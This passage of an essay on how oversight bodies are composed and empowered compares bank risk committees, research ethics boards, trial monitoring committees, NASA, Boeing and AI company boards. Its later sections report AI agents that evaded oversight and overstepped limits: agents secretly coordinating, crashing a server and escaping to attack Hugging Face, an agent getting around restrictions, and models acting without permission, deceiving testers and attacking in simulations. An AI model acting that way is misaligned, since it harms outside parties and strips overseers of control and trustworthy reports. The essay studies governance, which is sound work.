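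One explanation is that the committee's job changes how members use what they know. When a former banker on the full board hears about a new business, they think about how much it could earn, but on a risk committee they have to ask how the bank measured the danger and whether the measurement is sound. I prefer this kind of evidence for giving a safety committee a narrow task, but it isn't conclusive, because prudent banks may also have been better at choosing committee members.

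### Paying reviewers in shares

The bank studies offer little direct evidence on paying risk officers or directors in shares. American companies have to disclose only the pay of their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was usually not among them. Ellul and Yerramilli also left shares and options out of their measure of the officer's pay. They cite a study by Keys and others in which mortgage lenders that gave the risk manager a larger fraction of top executives' pay had fewer loan defaults. This is some evidence for paying reviewers well, since pay reflects rank and influence, but it doesn't show whether the pay should be in cash or shares.

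Researchers know more about chief executives. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when more of the chief executive's pay was in shares and options. If anything, those banks did worse. According to Aebi and colleagues' summary of the study, the chief executives apparently didn't see the crisis coming, because they didn't sell their shares or hedge against a fall beforehand, and they lost huge amounts of money.

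Owning shares gave these executives a strong reason to avoid ruining the bank, but it couldn't make them notice a danger they didn't believe in. The same limit would apply to a safety board. Owning shares might discourage a member from approving a model that she knew could destroy the company, but it wouldn't help her notice a hazard that the tests had missed.

Lucian Bebchuk and others found that the top five executives at each of two investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had taken out large sums in bonuses and share sales from 2000 onward, before the banks collapsed in 2008. Someone who can sell shares every year cares about this year's price, and may already be rich by the time a slow-building danger appears. But Cornett's study found that banks did better in the crisis when executives' pay depended more on performance, so the evidence against shares is mixed too.

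Suppose a safety board member holds $2 million of the developer's shares, and delaying a model would lower their value by 5%, or $100,000. An accident that destroyed the company would cost her the whole $2 million. If she considered only her shares, she should approve the model as long as the chance of such an accident is below 5%, which is far too high a risk to accept if the accident could also kill people. An accident that hurt outsiders but didn't destroy the company might cost her very little.

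If a safety board member couldn't sell her shares for ten years, a short delay would matter less to her, because the share price would have time to recover. But she would still bear only a small part of any harm to the public. The only way to remove the conflict is to give safety board members no shares, as with Anthropic's trustees.

A member with no stake in the company loses nothing from a false alarm, and may delay safe models too readily. But management already has plenty of reason to argue against delays, so it seems unnecessary to give reviewers a financial reason to do the same.

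### Committees that the law required

Dodd-Frank allows a better test of risk committees than the crisis does, because it forced some banks to set one up. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared these banks with other covered banks that already complied when the law passed. If risk fell by the same amount in both groups, the new committees probably weren't the cause. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with smaller banks that the law didn't cover.

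*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarizes 120 versions of these comparisons, which used different risk measures and methods. In 83% of them, the committee or the risk officer had no significant effect. Risk was significantly lower in 3% and significantly higher in 14%. The post concludes that the mandates didn't change how much risk banks took.

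The Dodd-Frank rules on risk committees and risk officers may not even have made banks write more about risk. Banks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in their annual reports for 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a summary of the research, reports that the increase was unrelated to those rules. The memory of the crisis could have had more influence, as could other parts of Dodd-Frank, such as tests of whether banks could survive a recession.

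The failure has several possible explanations. Banks may have treated the rule as a nuisance and appointed people who wouldn't interfere. The members may have lacked the skill to find serious problems. Some banks may have reduced their risks while others felt safer and took more. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They call this moral licensing, meaning that people who have done something responsible feel freer to act less responsibly elsewhere. Sagan gives a similar warning about people who feel protected.

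Stulz and colleagues offer the less cynical explanation that banks with no risk committee in 2010 may have been right that they didn't need one, so a new committee had little to add. A simple bank that mainly lends to local businesses can follow its risks through ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks. Stulz and colleagues also argue that a good risk committee needn't reduce risk, because directors who trust the measurements may reasonably accept more risk.

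This affects how far the result applies to AI, because a frontier developer is more like a large bank that trades complicated derivatives than a small-town lender, so a committee has more risks to find. But Stulz and colleagues also found that, among banks with over $10 billion in assets in 2006, those with a risk committee had no less risk in the crisis than those without. An earlier study by Hines and Peters concluded that voluntary committees were largely symbolic.

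Some interventions by regulators may have worked better. Gontarek and Belghitar (2018), in *Risk governance*, studied the standards that American banks adopted after regulators stepped in. They found that boards' practices on risk appetite (how much risk the board will accept) were strongly associated with both performance and tail risk. Requiring a board to write down its limits may do more than only requiring it to create a committee. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to have directors decide in advance which test results would stop a release.

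### What the committees do all day

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks in 2017. The chairs described a fairly active job, dealing mainly with the chief risk officer, often by phone between meetings. None described a chief executive who had tried to prevent this contact. One chair doubted that a risk officer could keep the job for long if senior directors stopped finding them straightforward. That gives the officer a reason to be candid with the board as well as loyal to the chief executive.

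People rarely describe their own committee as a rubber stamp, so the interviews are weak evidence that the committees made banks safer. The chairs also reported little disagreement with management over risk policy, averaging 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). Managers may have fixed problems before the committee saw them, or the committee may have seldom objected to anything.

The chairs' complaint about regulation is more persuasive, because it doesn't make them look better. They estimated that their committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for an inspection or responding to the last one. Stulz and colleagues conclude that these duties limited the committees' monitoring. The first task the AI companies have set for their board committees under the White House accord is to review compliance with it. A committee that meets a few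 times a year could easily spend most of its time on that review and have little left for dangers that no rule covers.

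## Review boards in medicine, spaceflight and aviation

Reviewers in medicine, spaceflight and aviation look for ways that an experiment or a product could kill people. Their work is closer to that of a safety body at an AI developer than the work of bank risk committees, which look mainly for ways a bank could lose money. The reviewers of medical research, drug trials, space shuttles and airliners differ a lot in who appoints them, who pays them and what they are allowed to see.

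### Research ethics boards

A research ethics board decides whether a study on human subjects can go ahead. It must ensure that the study minimizes risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator. Much of the board's power comes from outside the institution. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2012), a federal agency could return a university's funding application if the university didn't certify in time that its board had approved the research.

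The current rule, *IRB membership* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), requires an institutional review board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. At least one must be a scientist, one a nonscientist and one unaffiliated with the institution (Office of Research Integrity, *Human Subjects Brief History*). The institution usually chooses all of them. At one university, for example, the provost appoints the board after consulting faculty leaders (*IRB Composition*). That university also excludes anyone with a family member on its staff from the unaffiliated seat.

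One person can fill both the nonscientist's and the outsider's seat, so a board of five could consist of four of the university's own scientists and one outsider. Under majority voting, the four could approve a study over the outsider's objection. The World Health Organization's guidance is stricter. It states that boards should have enough lay members to influence decisions, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

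Evidence on what these members contribute is mixed. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* summarizes a study of the 28 nonscientists on 14 boards at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), who said they contributed actively and felt heard. In studies of academic health centers, however, nonscientists and unaffiliated members felt ill prepared and not respected. The NIH boards averaged two nonscientists each, and members may find it easier to speak up when they have an ally. But these findings are members' own impressions, and a board can listen to a member without changing its decision.

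Some outsiders also resemble the researchers more than the rule suggests. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* found that boards recruit lay members unsystematically, and that some of these members have close ties to the university or are retired doctors or scientists. Butcher (2020) writes in *Community Member's Perspective* that he joined a hospital's board to represent the public after talking to his physician, who headed it. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years, had served on such boards for 25 of those years, and had once worked at the same institution.

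Butcher was probably a very useful member, because he understood the proposals and no longer depended on research for his career. But he could hardly see them the way a patient with no scientific training would. Under federal guidance, as quoted by St. Olaf College, someone is a nonscientist only if their training and work would incline them to view research from outside the biomedical and behavioral sciences. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from filling every outside seat with retired AI researchers.

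The scoping review describes a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than federal rules do. Scientists may have grown too used to the risks, or the public may overestimate them, so adding lay members might reduce missed hazards, increase false alarms, or both.

Scientists on these boards have conflicts of their own. In a 2006 survey led by Eric Campbell, 36% of board members at American academic institutions had a financial relationship with industry in the previous year. *Members of the Same Club*, based on interviews with 46 board chairs, administrators and members at 34 institutions, adds that a member may want to help the researcher under review or may be competing with them. A competitor has a reason to delay a safe study. An AI developer would run the same risk if it appointed a reviewer who hoped to work for a rival.

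Outside members are also hard to keep. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, a survey of the chairs of 84 Brazilian boards, found that community representatives in particular tended not to stay long. Experienced members review proposals faster, so the scientists' advantage over the outsiders tends to grow.

### Committees that know more than the company

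A drug trial can pass its ethics review and then turn out to be dangerous, so drug companies often set up a data monitoring committee. This group of experts examines a trial's results as they come in and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. The company usually appoints the members. Most are doctors who know the disease or specialists in running trials, and the FDA wants a statistician among them. Apart from their pay for serving, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the company or its direct competitors.

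The data monitoring committee's biggest advantage is that it sees results the company doesn't. In many trials, patients and their doctors don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The company doesn't see how the two groups compare until the trial ends, because knowing might influence how it runs the trial. Until then, normally only the committee and the statistician who prepares its reports see the comparison.

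Suppose 2,000 elderly patients join a trial, and half take the drug while the other half take a placebo. After a year, 60 have had heart attacks. The company sees only this total, which may look normal for people of that age. The committee sees that 42 of the 60 were taking the drug and 18 the placebo. The company's own safety staff could not find this difference from the total, however skilled they were.

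In Adams and Ferreira's model, managers share less information with a tough board. But a drug company can't withhold a comparison it has never seen, so the committee can be independent without losing that information. The committee still relies on staff at the trial sites to record heart attacks correctly, and on the company to design a trial that measures the right things.

Independence and expertise can still conflict. The FDA warns that a very strict definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have probably worked with others in their field. It recommends controlling contact instead of forbidding it. Company representatives can attend an open session to discuss matters such as recruitment and answer questions, but they leave before the committee examines the comparison with only the statistician present. Companies haven't always respected this separation.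 Cytel's *The FDA's New Draft Guidance on DMCs* reports that around 2006 it wasn't uncommon for them to try to put their own employees on the committee or in the room.

The FDA also advises against members with strong views on the treatment, even those with no financial stake. A developer that followed this advice might have to turn away Christiano, who has publicly warned of catastrophe, and anyone who has publicly dismissed such warnings. That would leave few experts to choose from. The advice suits a drug trial better, because doctors can know a disease well without having made up their minds about a new drug.

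Committees agree on a written charter before they see any results, and it usually includes rules for stopping. These rules are needed partly because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect and a committee tests for one five times as results accumulate, with a 5% chance of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Committees therefore demand very strong evidence of benefit before stopping a trial early. They usually accept weaker evidence of harm, because continuing a harmful trial is worse than ending a harmless one.

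In 2002, the review committee for the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of hormone therapy, recommended ending the test of estrogen combined with progestin about three years early. The increase in breast cancer had passed a limit set in advance, and the treatment's risks exceeded its benefits overall. The government institute in charge of the trial agreed.

In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee, which had its own view of the data, complained to the company and to government scientists that the figure might rest on outdated information. Within days, the company published a figure of 76%. The difference was small, but an ordinary board of directors would probably not have known that newer data existed.

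These committees only advise, and the company makes the final decision. But the company can't easily hide the advice. If a committee warns of serious harm, the company has to investigate whether it must report the finding to the FDA. The FDA can also ask for the committee's records after the trial. It rarely requires a committee, though it strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious illness. Because trials with committees tend to be more dangerous, it is hard to measure how much harm the committees prevent.

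### NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

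NASA had plenty of safety staff, but their livelihoods depended on the managers they were supposed to oversee. Each program bought safety work from one of NASA's centers, and a program with less money could buy less of it. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles across the center, the shuttle program and headquarters. Before each launch, he ran a review for headquarters that covered his own work.

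The safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. In meetings, they could approve the engineers' conclusions or argue against people who nearly always had more information. Safety staff attended the main meetings about the foam during Columbia's flight, but the investigators found them largely silent.

Some engineers were worried, and a team assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the team had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The investigators thought managers should instead have had to prove that the shuttle was safe. The team's briefing took 40 minutes, but the issue got only three minutes when it reached the managers running the mission.

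The engineers also made the mistake of estimating the damage with a computer model designed for much smaller objects. The foam was about 400 times larger. The analysts had recently taken over this work from a more experienced team in California, and nobody asked that team for help. An independent safety officer who didn't know the model's limits could easily have accepted the result too. To catch the error, she would have needed the expertise to doubt the model and the freedom to insist on the pictures.

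The investigators' main recommendation was an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would set the shuttle's technical standards. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said in Warwick's report for Flightglobal. Only the authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly although a part doesn't meet a requirement. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

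The power over waivers mattered because NASA used them often. Its list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and about three quarters of these had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed for at least ten years. An AI developer might similarly have strict safety rules but let a manager approve any number of exceptions.

The investigators took the US Navy's nuclear reactor program as one of their models. Its engineers set technical requirements and are responsible for safety, and project managers don't control their funding. Its reviewers have the same kind of training as the people they check but don't share their budget or deadlines. The director serves for at least eight years. When nobody dissents, managers have to look for the weaknesses themselves. By 2003, the program had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years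 without a reactor accident.

The investigators also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center that checks rockets for the US Air Force. About 2.9% of the launches it verified failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The independent checks may not account for the whole difference. The Air Force may have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch, and a commercial company might reasonably accept more risk with a cheaper satellite.

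NASA had received similar advice before. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority and independence from NASA's programs. NASA created the office, but its head didn't get direct authority, and safety staff at NASA's centers still depended on the programs for funding. Congress's auditors criticized this in 1990. A review in 1999 found that the safety organization wasn't independent enough, and a task force in 2002 proposed giving independent safety staff one of three "keys" needed for every launch. NASA still hadn't centralized safety funding when Columbia was lost.

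After the accident, NASA created an independent engineering capacity before it resumed flights in July 2005, according to BTW Media. A separate group of experts judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before then. NASA's rules now also give formal technical authority to engineers and safety staff whose funding doesn't come from the programs they check. But the first shuttle to fly after the accident lost a large piece of foam from another part of its tank, and NASA paused flights again. Better reviewers had made it easier to stop and investigate, but they hadn't found every way the foam could come off.

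### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets manufacturers do some of its certification work under its supervision. Boeing has had this authority in its current form since 2009. The staff who do this work act on the FAA's behalf when they check whether a design meets the rules. They know the aircraft well and have legal authority that few company reviewers have, but Boeing employs and pays them.

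Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then ordered an expert review of how Boeing managed safety and used its delegated authority. The resulting FAA report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

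Boeing had already reorganized the management of these employees, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salary decisions and the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs first. Suppose an engineer refuses to certify a part, and the delay costs her division a lot of money. Nobody overrules her, but a year later a manager gives her a low ranking. She can't prove that the refusal was the reason, though her colleagues may suspect it was.

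Even when a safety team reports to a separate executive, its members can still depend on other managers for raises and promotions. Caputo's proposal to let executives dismiss a safety team's leaders only for cause would protect those leaders from being fired without cause, but not from a small raise or a poor ranking.

The panel also found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of Boeing on safety culture. Some employees, including ones who did certification work, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing, and many employees didn't understand their own part in them. A director who read only the procedures would have had a much better impression of the company than its employees had.

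Boeing's board had no committee with specific responsibility for aircraft safety until August 2019, when it created an Aerospace Safety Committee after the second 737 MAX crash. The committee's first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines and so knew the kind of safety program that the Columbia investigators admired. In 2021, a Delaware judge cited the earlier lack of such a committee as one reason for letting a stockholder lawsuit against the directors continue.

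In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 Max 9 in flight because workers hadn't reinstalled four bolts. This doesn't prove that the committee was useless, since it may have helped to prevent other accidents. But directors can't inspect bolts themselves, so they depend on factory workers to report problems and on managers to pass those reports on.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it was tracking the completion of each one. NASA had no regulator that could do this for the shuttle, which may help explain why it went so long without fixing the funding of its safety staff.

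### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could adopt some of these arrangements by itself. Others work because a regulator can refuse to fund a study, approve a drug or certify an aircraft.

| Arrangement | Could a developer adopt it alone? | What a regulator could add |
|---|---|---|
| The committee meets privately with its own analyst | Yes | A right to question the committee directly |
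| The committee agrees on stopping rules before testing | Yes | A copy of the rules that the company can't quietly change |
| Safety staff have a separate budget | Yes, but executives or directors could reverse it | A minimum budget, or a warning before any cut |
| Only independent engineers can grant exceptions | Yes | Penalties for going around them |
| Managers don't see some of the results | In part | A reason for managers to accept this |
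| Work can't start without the board's approval | Only as a promise | Legal force |

Private meetings with an analyst may be the easiest practice to copy. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask managers to present a model and answer questions, then privately review the raw test results with an analyst who works only for the committee. A developer could also forbid managers from influencing the pay and ranking of anyone who does this work.

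Stopping rules should specify how many times the company can repeat a test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the company makes three independent attempts and reports only the best result, the chance of a reported pass rises to 49%. A committee can't detect this from the final pass alone, but it can if it sets the number of attempts in advance and receives every result.

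An AI developer would find it much harder to copy the practice of hiding results from managers. A drug company accepts this because early knowledge of the results can bias a trial, and the FDA may then distrust the trial. An AI developer doesn't need a regulator to trust its tests in the same way, and its researchers have to see the results to fix the model. But a committee could keep a few tests secret until the release decision. If a model does well on the tests its developers know and badly on the secret ones, they may have trained it, perhaps unintentionally, to pass the familiar tests without making it safe. The committee would need skilled people to write new tests regularly, since the developers would learn about each test once the committee used it.

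The power to stop work before it starts is the hardest for a company to create for itself. A university that abolished its ethics board for rejecting a profitable study would risk losing federal money. But a developer that set up a similar board voluntarily could change the board's powers, and the state laws on AI developers don't require such a board's approval for a release.

If a government started approving models, it would probably have the same difficulty as the FAA, because many of the people best able to check a model work for the companies that build them. It could authorize some of those employees to act on its behalf, as the FAA does at Boeing. It would then be wise to take decisions about their pay and layoffs away from their managers before any of them has to refuse a release.

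## When AI companies' safety bodies were overruled, bypassed or heeded

Most safety bodies at AI companies have no regulator to enforce their decisions. If management ignores them, their members can protest, resign or look for allies among staff, investors and the press. Only a few cases have become public since 2019, and each is a single event with nothing to compare it to.

### Google's advisory council, 2019

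In March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. All eight members, including a philosopher, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company, came from outside Google. The company planned four meetings that year. The council could only advise, and Google could close it at any time.

One member of Google's council was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

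Google had chosen people with a wide range of political views, and the council lost the trust of the staff whose work it was meant to discuss as a result. A council with different members might have survived. But Google's council never reviewed a product, so we can't tell from this case whether the outsiders would have given good advice or whether Google would have followed it.

### Axon's ethics board, 2019 and 2022

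Axon's ethics board also consisted of outsiders who could only advise, but it lasted about four years and had some influence. In 2019, it recommended against putting face recognition on police body cameras, partly because the technology wasn't reliable enough, and Axon agreed.

The board later considered a small trial of Taser-equipped police drones, and in 2022 a majority of members recommended against it. Within weeks, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced plans for Taser drones in schools without consulting the board. This project was much bigger than the trial the board had just opposed. Most members resigned, and Smith paused the project within days of announcing it.

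The resignations may have helped to stop the drones. But people outside the board also criticized the plan heavily, so it's hard to say how much the members contributed.

Axon followed the board's advice in 2019 and ignored it in 2022, though the board had the same power and a similar kind of membership in both years. One likely reason is that Smith cared much more about the drones, and a company can easily accept advice against a product it wasn't eager to sell.

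### The GPT-4 test in India, 2022

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, made up of people from both companies, that was supposed to review new models before their public release. It therefore had a mirrored composition, but on paper it had more power than the boards at Google and Axon.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

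OpenAI's directors also learned of the test late. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, an employee mentioned it to an outside director after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had brought it up. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. When Helen Toner, an outside director, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

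We can't tell from this case what the joint board would have decided if Microsoft had asked it, or whether a review would have found much. Microsoft said that reviewers had approved the wider release of the new Bing in February 2023, yet the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Outside members might not have made a difference, since they too would have needed someone to tell them about the test. A member who worked in Microsoft's search division might have heard about it in time.

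### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Three of the board's six members worked for the company: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the policy researcher Toner, Adam D'Angelo and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The board had more formal power than most safety bodies have had. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and Time points out that its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

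Sutskever and the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned as chief executive five days later, and all of them except D'Angelo left the board.

OpenAI's outside directors depended on insiders for much of their evidence. In pretrial testimony in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the directors' request. Many of its examples came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He hadn't shown it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the problem disappear. The directors therefore had more information than most outsiders get, but they hadn't heard Altman's response to it.

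Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. These accounts can both be largely true, because the directors may have thought they couldn't oversee safety without being able to rely on what the chief executive told them, even if they had no particular dangerous product in mind.

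More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them owned shares in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and had been about to get a chance to sell some. If most of the staff left, those shares could lose nearly all their value. Once enough people had signed, even an employee with shares who privately thought the directors were right had a strong financial reason to sign too.

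Money probably wasn't the only reason employees signed the letter. Many liked Altman, and the directors had given them almost no explanation. The law firm's review criticized the directors for acting quickly and without warning important stakeholders. The letter doesn't show how many people would have signed if they had owned no shares, or if the board had published its evidence on the first day.

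Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, which made the employees' threat to leave believable. The directors could legally keep Altman out of OpenAI, but they couldn't stop its researchers from taking their knowledge to Microsoft and continuing their work there with fewer restrictions. The board might then have won the dispute but made AI development less safe.

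The composition of OpenAI's board helped it act against Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board wasn't obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023. Four votes were enough on the remaining six-member board, but the vote would have been tied if one of the three outsiders had sided with Altman. The board then failed because it had no control over the staff and the money.

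The defeat also changed who oversaw safety. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, writes that the new directors seemed less worried about catastrophic harm and that almost half of the company's safety researchers had left since the change. The board's membership partly determined the result of the dispute, which then determined who sat on the board afterwards, so it is risky to infer causes from the membership of OpenAI's board at any one time.

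Toner and McCauley later argued in the Economist that even well-intentioned self-regulation by companies would be unenforceable under the pressure of huge profits, and that governments had to take an active role. Their opinion carries some weight because they had tried to use one of the strongest internal checks at any AI company. But they also had a reason to blame the system more than their own handling of the dismissal.

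The case also worried Anthropic's investors and clients, who asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Time reports that he told them it couldn't. A trust that could suddenly remove the chief executive might make it harder for Anthropic to raise money, so the company had a reason to reassure investors about that power, even though it was supposed to make the trust useful.

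### Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough for its models. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees, the group whose membership differed most from management, could therefore comment on changes but not veto them, though they could have threatened to replace directors. According to Time, Anthropic also promised the trustees advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business.

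The procedure doesn't reveal whether the trustees agreed with the change or objected and were overruled. A careful trustee could well have agreed, because if one company pauses while its rivals continue, less careful developers may still build equally dangerous models. A critic would reply that Anthropic made the promise precisely for the moment when keeping it became hard. The company clearly weakened a safety commitment, but it isn't clear that management overruled a safety body to do so.

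It also shows a limit of any committee that applies the company's own rules. If the board relaxes the rule on pausing, the committee can apply the new rule perfectly and still approve a model that the old rule would have stopped.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In May, a team noticed that the agents, which were supposed to work separately, were communicating on a message board they had made. Not For Private Gain describes what followed. On June 27, employees connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents then found another way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend.

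Employees seem to have made these decisions as part of their ordinary work. The Safety and Security Committee could have required changes, but it isn't known whether anyone told its members about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

After the attack, OpenAI immediately paused some uses of its most advanced models in its research systems. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. The company acknowledged that the stricter security had been very costly and had delayed its research.

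OpenAI's announcement refers only to what "we" decided. Altman used the same word in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Neither mentions a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or a request from the Safety and Security Committee. Either body could have asked for the pause, or Altman and his executives could have decided on it themselves. It is also unclear who decided to restart the largest training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to the new safety and security requirements but doesn't name who judged that the run met them.

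OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising them for Astra instead. If the executives who wanted to restart the run also wrote the conditions for restarting it, an independent check would have been especially valuable.

OpenAI also changed who could stop a run in an emergency. When its new monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The researchers may well be reluctant to interrupt their own work, but because the rule makes a pause the default, it could help employees make better decisions without making them any more independent.

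A month later, the rule or something like it had an early test. On September 20, an agent in training got around its restrictions and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, the people responding took much longer than 30 minutes, though they may have spent the time checking whether it was false.

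OpenAI then paused training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models until it had better precautions. Mint doesn't say which executive or committee ordered this. The summer's events are good evidence that OpenAI can stop expensive work after an accident, but much weaker evidence about its safety bodies. They don't show whether anyone there could have stopped it beforehand.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

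On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and for telling them what it had done. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission. It was also more deceptive than the previous version in internal tests, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

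The model was also better at persisting when a task became difficult. Jain told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that there was a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. A reviewer needed technical judgment to decide how much persistence was too much, since a model that asks permission at every step is safe but nearly useless.

Jain explained the decision, but neither CBS News nor the other reports identify the person or body that made it. None of the reports mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, so the case shouldn't be counted as a success for either.

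The committee may not have had to act, because it has nothing to stop once staff decide against a release. But Jain's team could also have withdrawn the model because it expected the committee to object, much as British ministers sometimes drop measures they expect the House of Lords to defeat.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with acting against its commercial interests. OpenAI decided to scrap the model a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson is unconvinced by suspicions that this was a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful, partly because investors had been responding badly to news about safety problems. He still thinks a private company shouldn't be making such decisions, because its competitors may be less careful and the public can't check its reasons.

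OpenAI's decision to release the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, makes it harder to conclude that the company's process is reliable. Before the release in September, OpenAI tested whether the model would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. It never tried to, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried in 56% of the tests. But on the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in the institute's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

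The two sets of tests differed, so their results don't contradict each other. The model also often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation. But OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and outside testers found a problem that the company's own tests had apparently missed. Insiders' willingness to hold back a model after bad test results is little evidence of what they would do if their tests missed a problem.

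### Composition once power is taken into account

The table lists the cases where the safety body's members are known, and includes the Safety and Security Committee's record as Kolter described it in court.

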